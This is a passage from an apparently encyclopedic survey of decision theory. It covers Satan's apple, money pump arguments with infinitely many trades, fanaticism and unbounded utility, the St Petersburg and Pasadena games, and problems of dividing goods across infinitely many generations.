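They use this result to show that in every equilibrium, meaning every set of credences that the rule leaves unchanged, each q_n is either 0 or 1. If the doubts have an infinite sum, there is no real risk that Eve will take everything, so taking each piece has the higher expected utility. The rule then raises any q_n strictly between 0 and 1, so an equilibrium can't contain one. If the sum is finite, the risk is so high after some point that refusing is always better. The rule lowers any q_n after that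 point that is less than 1, so in equilibrium they must all equal 1. Now consider the last of the finitely many earlier credences that is strictly between 0 and 1, if there is one. If Eve is certain to refuse some later piece, taking this one is safe and the rule raises its q_n. If she is certain to take all the later pieces, the rule lowers it. In both cases the rule changes q_n, so the credences were not in equilibrium.

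Some of these equilibria are good for Eve. For example, if q₅ = 0 and all her other credences are 1, she takes four pieces, worth 15/16, and refuses the fifth because she is sure that taking it would lead her to take all the rest. Causal decision theory can therefore recommend refusing a piece in the simplified apple. In the original apple, the offers continue after a refusal, so refusing a piece doesn't protect her from taking all the rest. Bartha and colleagues leave it unclear whether their approach extends to every version.

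Other equilibria are strange because the rule can never move a credence away from 0 or 1. Suppose q₃ and q₅ are 0 and the rest are 1. If Eve took piece 3, she would also take piece 4 and then stop, ending with 15/16 instead of 3/4. Taking piece 3 has the higher expected utility, but q₃ stays at 0 because multiplying 0 by anything gives 0. Bartha and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Likewise, if every credence is 1, Eve stays certain of her ruin, although refusing piece 1 would save her.

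Every equilibrium, including the good one, has this weakness, since at least one of Eve's credences favours the worse act. If she is certain to refuse two or more pieces, she would do better to take the earliest of them. If she is certain to refuse just one, she expects to take every piece after it, though refusing would be better at each of those later pieces. Repairing the model with a rule that always moves some probability to the better act, even when that act's probability is 0, would leave no equilibrium, and Eve could deliberate for ever without settling on what to expect of herself.

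The choice of rule also matters in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers have used models of this kind to argue that reflecting on one's own beliefs and desires doesn't bring evidential decision theory into line with causal decision theory there. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* argues that it can, given a better account of deliberation.

### If nothing stops her

Neither Eve's desire for apple nor her desire to stay in the Garden looks irrational. So if no solution gives her a reason to stop, her case is a counterexample to inferring that preferences are irrational because they lead to a sure loss. Bartha and colleagues conclude that money pump arguments would then be invalid, including those against cyclic preferences. Alex might still be irrational, but losing money would not prove it.

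Martin Peterson reached a similar conclusion in 2016 with a case called Jacob's Ladder. Jacob receives an endless series of offers to bet on coin tosses. Each bet looks favourable, but if he keeps betting indefinitely, he will lose his stake with probability 1. The same thing happens in a simpler game where each toss either triples a player's money or takes all of it. A player who starts with £1 has an expected holding of £1.5^n after n tosses, but only a 1/2^n chance of having anything left. Peterson thinks that if even people who maximise expected utility are open to sure losses, we should reconsider how much force pragmatic arguments have.

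In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, Adam Bales defends causal decision theory against both cases. He argues that a loss counts against a theory only if the agent can foresee it, could have avoided it, and gets no compensation for it, such as a chance of gain. Suppose that refusing a bet ends the offers. If Jacob is certain that he will accept all the later bets, he knows that accepting this one will cost him his stake, so under causal decision theory he should refuse. If he isn't certain, he doesn't foresee the loss, and the chance of stopping while ahead may be worth the risk. Bales applies the same reasoning to an agent who deliberates as Skyrms describes. Only Jacob's beliefs when he finally decides count, so he can't combine an early certainty that he will lose with a later doubt that makes the bet attractive.

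Pragmatic arguments rely on the claim that a series of choices is irrational if the agent could foresee that an available alternative was better. Bales starts from this claim and applies it to Satan's apple, where every series has a better alternative. By this standard every series is irrational, so Eve's loss doesn't count specifically against causal decision theory.

This seems too quick, because stopping after twenty pieces gives Eve nearly everything she wants, while in the simplified apple, taking every piece is the worst thing she can do. A standard that treats the two alike cannot show that a theory is not at fault for leading her to the second. Meacham's rule, which accepts strategies that come close enough to the best, can distinguish them.

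### Exploitation and missed gains

Gustafsson denies that foresighted agents with ordinary preferences would accept every trade in an infinite pump. His argument also applies to Eve's broker, assuming a refusal ends the trading. Suppose rationality required Eve to accept every swap. She could predict this at the start and see that accepting the first swap leads to −10.25, while refusing leaves her at −9. So she should refuse, which contradicts the supposition. Gustafsson also argues that rationality doesn't even permit her to accept every swap. Here he uses a more cautious principle, which forbids an act if one of its rationally permitted outcomes is worse than every such outcome of an alternative.

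The argument doesn't rely on binding, and Gustafsson presents it as an answer to Arntzenius and colleagues. But it works only if a refusal ends the offers, so it doesn't save Eve in the original apple case.

The proof also doesn't show what she should do instead. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that if a pump starts from a tolerable position, she should walk away at once, because any later stopping point would be arbitrary. In the simplified apple case, this means eating nothing. If she planned to stop after some enormous number of trades, she would have no reason to stick to that number when she reached it. She could refuse each offer with some small fixed probability, which would make her certain to stop eventually, but when the roll came up "refuse" she might be tempted to roll again.

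Gustafsson says that in such cases an agent has to forgo some sure benefit whatever she does, so forgoing one can't be a sign of irrationality. But he thinks paying for something she could have kept for free still can be. Bales considers a similar distinction, on which only a loss relative to the agent's starting point is irrational, and rejects it as a bias towards the status quo. If Bales is right, it is hard to see why paying a broker a dollar should be worse than passing up two dollars. If Gustafsson is right, money pumps can still show that preferences are irrational, because agents with reasonable preferences can always avoid being exploited, even when they can't get the most from their situation.

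### How far the verdict reaches

Even if Eve is a counterexample, money pump arguments with finitely many trades can still succeed with a narrower premise. When an agent with transitive preferences has finitely many options, there is at least one to which the agent prefers no other. So if Alex prefers some other computer to each one he could choose, his preferences must be at fault. Eve has no best option either, but only because she has infinitely many to choose from.

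The finite arguments can also work on agents who plan ahead. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz defend such a pump in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. Suppose Alex owns computer A and, as before, prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader first offers to leave him alone for a dollar. If Alex declines, the trader will offer him B for his A, and if he declines that too, C for his A. Alex reasons backwards. At the last step he would take C, so at the step before he would take B, which he prefers to C. His first choice is therefore between paying a dollar to keep A and ending up with B. He pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

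Even some arguments with infinitely many trades may work. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* defends one for countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events happens equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Someone breaks this rule if they are certain that a lottery with infinitely many tickets will have a winner but give each ticket probability 0 of winning. They will pay £1 for a bet that returns £1 if any ticket wins. For each ticket, they will also promise, at no charge, to pay £1 if it wins. When a ticket wins, they collect £1 and pay out £1, so they lose the £1 they paid for the bet.

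Richard Pettigrew had rejected all such arguments in 2020, because Vann McGee's infinite series of coin bets guarantees a loss even for people whose probabilities satisfy all the axioms. Lopez-Wild replies that the trouble with McGee's series is the mismatch between the expected values of its finite parts and that of the whole, not its infinite length. In his version each bet has an expected value of £1, so the first n bets together have an expected value of £n, yet the whole series is certain to lose £1. He would admit an infinite set of bets only if the expected values of its finite parts approach the expected value of the whole. Under that condition, a Dutch book can be made against people whose probabilities are only finitely additive, but not against those whose probabilities are countably additive.

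Lopez-Wild partly justifies this restriction by pointing out that McGee's bets need unlimited stakes, which no casino could cover. The stakes in Eve's money pump are small, so that point doesn't exclude it, but the test does, because there is a gap between her position after finitely many swaps and her position after all of them. If the test is right for trades as well as bets, Eve's case undermines only the money pump arguments that contain such a gap, and a finite series of trades never contains one.

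## Later work on unbounded value, infinite ethics and fanaticism

The 2014 paper cites no work on fanaticism or infinite ethics. Fanaticism is the view that any certain finite good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough finite good. Infinite ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes that involve infinitely many people or infinite amounts of value. The paper's connection to both topics is a shared structure, and only parts of it are explicit in the later literature. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, reply to Arntzenius and colleagues, and Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, discusses Satan's apple by name. The double-or-nothing game and the comparison between the apple and a cake, both below, only illustrate the shared structure.

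### Double or nothing

A player stakes one unit of value on a game. Each round has a 60 per cent chance of doubling what she holds and a 40 per cent chance of reducing it to zero. She may stop after any round. Each round multiplies her expected value by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so planning to play one more round always increases it.

| Plan | Chance of having anything left | Holding in that case | Expected value |
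|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the stake | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Play 1 round | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Play 10 rounds | 0.6% | 1,024 | 6.2 |
| Play 20 rounds | 0.004% | 1,048,576 | 38 |
| Play 50 rounds | 1 in 124 billion | about 10^15 | 9,100 |
| Play for ever | 0 | – | 0 |

The plans converge to "play for ever", since each round is included in every plan from some point in the sequence onwards. Their expected values grow without bound, but a player who never stops loses everything with probability 1. So this is a discontinuity at infinity, and the player's preferences are transfinitely intransitive.

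Fanaticism concerns only the finite plans. Someone who prefers playing fifty rounds to keeping the stake gives up a guaranteed payoff for a 1 in 124 billion chance of a huge prize. Longer plans make that chance arbitrarily small.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a story with better odds. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten years with probability 0.999, then for one good for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of a per cent. After 50,000 trades the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

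This sequence is finite, so it has no limit option and no discontinuity at infinity. If each ticket is better than the one before it, then by transitivity the last is better than the first, as with the self-torturer's settings.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of risky options must be timid, be reckless, or deny that "better than" is transitive, and that all three views are unattractive. On a timid theory, it can be right to pass up an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. On a reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, for any sure good and any probability, however small, some finite prize at that probability is better than the sure good.

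### The case for fanaticism

Few philosophers have defended fanaticism except as a consequence of maximising expected value. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for it from weaker assumptions. His main example is a choice between two ways of donating $2,000. The first is certain to save a life from malaria. The second pays for research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. If fanaticism is true, some finite number of blissful lives would be enough to make the second donation better, and infinitely many are better still.

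Wilkinson's opening argument resembles the devil's trades. Saving ten billion lives with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one for certain. Lowering the probability by another millionth of its value also seems worthwhile if the number of lives grows enough. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, and by transitivity this gamble is still better than saving one life for certain. Wilkinson admits that someone could reject a step, but his stronger arguments concern the consequences of doing so. For instance, that person's ranking of two options can depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, although neither option affects it.

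Beckstead and Thomas give a similar example with distant galaxies. Let *p* be a trillion times *q*, and *N* a trillion times *n*. Option B creates *n* lives here with probability *q*, while option C creates *N* lives here with probability *p*. C looks far better. Suppose, though, that *n* lives will exist in a remote galaxy exactly when C would succeed. Counting the whole universe, B gives a probability *p* + *q* of at least *n* lives, and C gives a probability *p* of *n* + *N* lives. On a timid theory, C is not better for some such numbers, because the small loss of probability outweighs any gain in lives. Without the remote galaxy, C could be better on the same theory.

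Rejecting fanaticism also conflicts with more abstract principles. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows that one can't satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality while holding that "better than" never runs in a circle, that a minimal dominance principle is true, and that any outcome could be better or worse.

Fanaticism also conflicts with dominance principles. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* gives a short proof, which uses a series of prizes, starting with "nothing", where a coin flip between nothing and the next prize is always better than the current prize for certain. A lottery offers a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of prize 1, a 1/8 chance of prize 2 and so on. Each possible result is then replaced with the coin flip that is better than it. The chance of nothing is still 1/2, the chance of prize 1 is half of the original 1/2, the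 chance of prize 2 is half of the original 1/4, and so on, so the new lottery is the same as the old one. If improving every possible result improves a lottery, as dominance requires, this lottery is better than itself.

An earlier paper by Tarsney, *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), offers a way to decline long shots without ignoring small probabilities. It proposes that rationality requires only that agents reject stochastically dominated options, but that they should compare options by the total value of the world, including the part they can't affect. Agents are very uncertain about that part, and with enough uncertainty, an ordinary option with a higher expected value will stochastically dominate its rivals. This happens much less easily when the option's advantage depends on a minuscule chance of an astronomical prize, so agents can often rationally refuse such gambles.

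### What a ceiling on utility can fix

The most familiar way to stop the double-or-nothing player is to bound her utilities. Suppose holding *w* units has utility *w*/(*w* + 10), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Keeping the stake is then worth 0.091, playing one round 0.100, two rounds 0.103 and three rounds 0.096, so she should play twice and stop. The discontinuity also disappears. A plan of *n* rounds is worth at most 0.6^*n*, so its value approaches 0 as *n* grows, and playing for ever is also worth 0.

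A ceiling on utility doesn't solve the apple problem, where utilities are already bounded. Pruss suggests that an agent should maximise expected utility at each choice if the overall outcome is just the sum of the separate outcomes, and if the options at each step are finite in number, fixed in advance and independent of what happens at other steps, and have well-defined utilities. The apple isn't a counterexample to this principle, because expulsion isn't the sum of anything Eve gets from individual pieces. Double-or-nothing isn't one either, because what the player can win in one round depends on whether she has survived the earlier ones.

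Pruss does describe a counterexample in *Expected utility maximization* (2022). On day *n*, someone can pay half a unit for a 1/2^*n* chance of winning 2^*n* units. The expected winnings are always 1 unit, so the expected profit on each bet is half a unit. But the chances of winning (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) have a finite sum, so by a standard theorem a person who always bets will, with probability 1, win only finitely many times and then go on paying forever. The chance of winning even once after day 100 is less than 1 in 2^100.

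Here the sums are ordinary and the bets are independent, but the prizes must grow without limit. If no prize could be worth more than 1,000 units, the expected winnings from the bet on day 11 would be less than half a unit, and the agent would stop. So a ceiling on utility removes the cases that depend on ever larger prizes, such as Pruss's bets and double-or-nothing, but leaves the cases in which infinitely many choices together trigger a penalty.

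Pruss also gives the game a moral version, in which there are infinitely many people and person *n* is offered only the bet from day *n*. If they all accept, then with probability 1 finitely many people win a finite amount and infinitely many people pay. This bears on Wilkinson's answer to Bradley Monton, who had argued that agents who live only once won't have enough chances to win a fanatical bet. Wilkinson replies that the fate of the world depends on countless agents, and that if enough of them take such bets, some will win. That reply works when they all face the same gamble, but in Pruss's game each person's chance of winning is half the previous person's, so adding more people doesn't help.

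The word "continuity" has two senses here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that arguments for bounded utility often use a continuity axiom about lotteries, which says that if B lies between A and C in an agent's preferences, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Eve satisfies this axiom. With Meacham's numbers, for example, a 1/19 chance of "take every piece" and an 18/19 chance of "take piece 1 only" is exactly as good to her as taking nothing. But she lacks the continuity that Bartha and colleagues discuss, which concerns sequences of profiles and their limits.

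### Lin's wasted journey

Russell and Isaacs think the St Petersburg game has a more basic problem than its infinite expected value. They imagine Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount, however large, and respects dominance. The game is worth more to her than any finite sum. But it always pays a finite sum, so it is worth less to her than anything better than every finite sum, such as true love or an infinite fortune. The game therefore has no fair value, because nothing she could have for certain would be worth exactly as much to her. Inventing new kinds of utility doesn't help, because any outcome with the proposed utility would be better or worse than the game.

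Pruss offers a tentative answer in *Hyperreal expected value* (2022). Hyperreal numbers include infinite and infinitely small numbers as well as the ordinary ones. He gives gambles values from a larger hyperreal system than the one used to measure their prizes. This preserves dominance but requires a rule that the value of a gamble can never be a prize.

Lin's preferences also lead her into a sure loss. She already owns a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger in Long Beach offers to swap it for B, a ticket to a separate game with the same rules, and to add $100. The journey costs $50, so trading would leave her with B and an extra $50, and she makes the trip. Before they trade, she learns that the first head in game B came on toss four, which makes ticket B worth $16. Ticket A is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer, as she would have done whatever B had paid.

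Foresight doesn't solve the problem. In another version, the stranger is coming to her, and she can pay $50 to prevent the visit. If they meet, she will learn what ticket A pays and can then pay $100 to swap it for B. She knows that any finite result for A will make her want to swap. For now, she prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100, so she pays to keep the stranger away, even though she could have met him and kept her ticket.

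Russell and Isaacs trace both losses to a violation of the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into finitely or countably many cases, each with a positive probability. If option B is at least as good as option A in every case, then B is at least as good overall, and if B is also strictly better in some case, then it is better overall. The options are compared in each case given what the agent would know in that case, which may leave other things uncertain. Lin prefers ticket B given any result for ticket A, and ticket A given any result for ticket B. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible, so she violates it. With only finitely many cases, the principle reduces to Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle, which is central to expected utility theory.

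Arntzenius and colleagues had argued that rationality does not require an agent to choose dominant options in infinite cases. Russell and Isaacs find two arguments for this. The first is that when there are infinitely many strategies, every strategy may be dominated by another. They agree that choosing a dominated strategy isn't especially blameworthy then, but Lin could have stayed at home, and no strategy dominates that. The second argument is that a series of choices can't be irrational if each choice in it is faultless. Russell and Isaacs reply that this has nothing to do with infinity. If the argument works, it also undermines the corresponding argument for Savage's principle, which involves only finitely many cases.

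This narrows the conditional conclusion that Bartha and colleagues drew about money pumps. In the simplified apple case, Eve has no undominated profile. If nothing gives her a reason to stop, her case shows that a sure loss doesn't prove an agent irrational when every option has a better one. Her case doesn't show this for Lin, who passed up an undominated option.

Alex, who has cyclic preferences about computers, is harder to classify. For each computer, there is another he prefers, so he could offer the same excuse as Eve. But if a loss means having the same computer and less money, he could have avoided it by refusing every trade, and no series of trades would have left him with the same computer and more money.

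Bounded utilities would let Lin avoid the problem, but Russell and Isaacs show that she doesn't strictly need them. She only needs there to be no infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from some fixed baseline. This allows some goods to be infinitely better than others, as long as the hierarchy of goods has a top level.

Russell and Isaacs are uneasy about where this leads. Vann McGee objected that if utility is bounded, a thousand years of bliss starting far enough in the future would be worth less to us than a Snickers bar today. A person might also reasonably prefer any chance of a long enough life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, and the principle rules this out. Russell and Isaacs find this preference sensible and the preference for the Snickers bar weird. They end by saying that they are not sure what to think.

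### The cake and the charitable trust

The problem can arise in ethics without chance. Suppose we divide one cake equally among the first *n* generations, and each generation's utility is the square root of its share. Each gets 1/*n* of the cake and a utility of 1/√*n*, so total utility is *n* × 1/√*n* = √*n*, which increases with every generation we include. With 4 generations the total is 2, and with 100 it is 10. But each generation's share shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the divisions converge to one in which nobody gets any cake and total utility is 0.

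The economist David Gale used a cake problem of this kind in his 1967 work on optimal economic growth. The problem shows that a planner who counts all generations equally may have no best plan.

As with the apple, the gap remains even when value has a ceiling. If a generation's utility from a share *x* is *x*/(1 + *x*), the totals are *n*/(*n* + 1), which rise from 1/2 towards 1, while the limit division is still worth 0. Giving less weight to later generations closes the gap. If each generation counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, the best equal division in the square-root version is among the first 12 generations, and including more lowers the total. But the planner then treats people as less important merely because they live later.

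Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, describes a dilemma for altruists who want to do as much good as possible. A trust earns compound interest, and there will always be people in need, so its founders could always help more people by spending the money later. Landesman presents this as an infinite series of ever better options with no best one. If the founders always wait, they help nobody, much as the owner of EverBetter wine never gets a drink. Unlike the cake, the trust grows over time, but in both cases each improvement moves towards an outcome that benefits no one.

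As in Eve's case, no stopping point is the right one. Her loss from stopping early soon becomes trivial, but the loss with the square-root cake never does. Stopping at a million generations gives a total of 1,000, and going on to four million would double it.

### When expected value is undefined

In all these cases the limit option has a definite value, which is simply much too low. Some gambles have no expected value at all. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss *n*, the player wins 2^*n*/*n* units when *n* is odd and loses that many when *n* is even. Adding up the contributions in order gives

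1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … ≈ 0.69.

But adding the same terms in a different order can give half that number, or any other number, and the rules of the game give no reason to prefer one order. If the game is called off after toss *n*, its expected value is well defined, and as *n* grows these values approach 0.69. So the expected values of the shortened games have a limit, but the full game has no expected value to compare with it.

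Several philosophers have tried to compare such games without giving each one a number. Colyvan subtracts the payoffs of one game from those of the other, case by case, and takes the expected value of the difference. The Altadena game pays one dollar more than Pasadena in every case, so it is one dollar better. Bartha, in work that predates the 2014 paper, measures the difference between two options against the difference between two others. Kenny Easwaran argues that over enough plays, the average payoff of the Pasadena game is almost certain to be close to 0.69, which gives a reason to value the game at that number after all.

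Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the problem extends beyond imaginary games. He combines three views that many philosophers accept: lives matter equally whenever and wherever they occur, the value of an outcome is the total value of the lives in it, and the best option is the one with the highest expected value. If the expected total value of the future is undefined, these views imply that no option is better than any other, or even as good as itself.

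This result follows if somebody might one day play a Pasadena game for moral stakes, because any positive probability of that leaves the value of the whole future undefined. Wilkinson concedes that we might reasonably give it probability zero, and relies more on a model of life spreading through space. Isolated settlements die out or found new ones at random, and the expansion of the universe eventually puts them beyond one another's reach, so no single disaster can end them all. Their total lifetime can be enormous, and the average value of life in them may be positive or negative. In this model, the probability of extreme totals, good and bad, falls so slowly as the totals grow that the expected value doesn't exist. If we give the model any positive probability, we can't calculate expected values for any real choice, including one between two charities.

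Wilkinson finds that many existing extensions of expected value theory can't compare the options this model produces. Sensitivity to risk could limit the effect of the extremes, but he tries to keep the three views without it, and describes a stronger extension that may be able to rank such options. Even if it can, planners dividing a cake among generations would still have no best number of generations, because they already know the value of every division.
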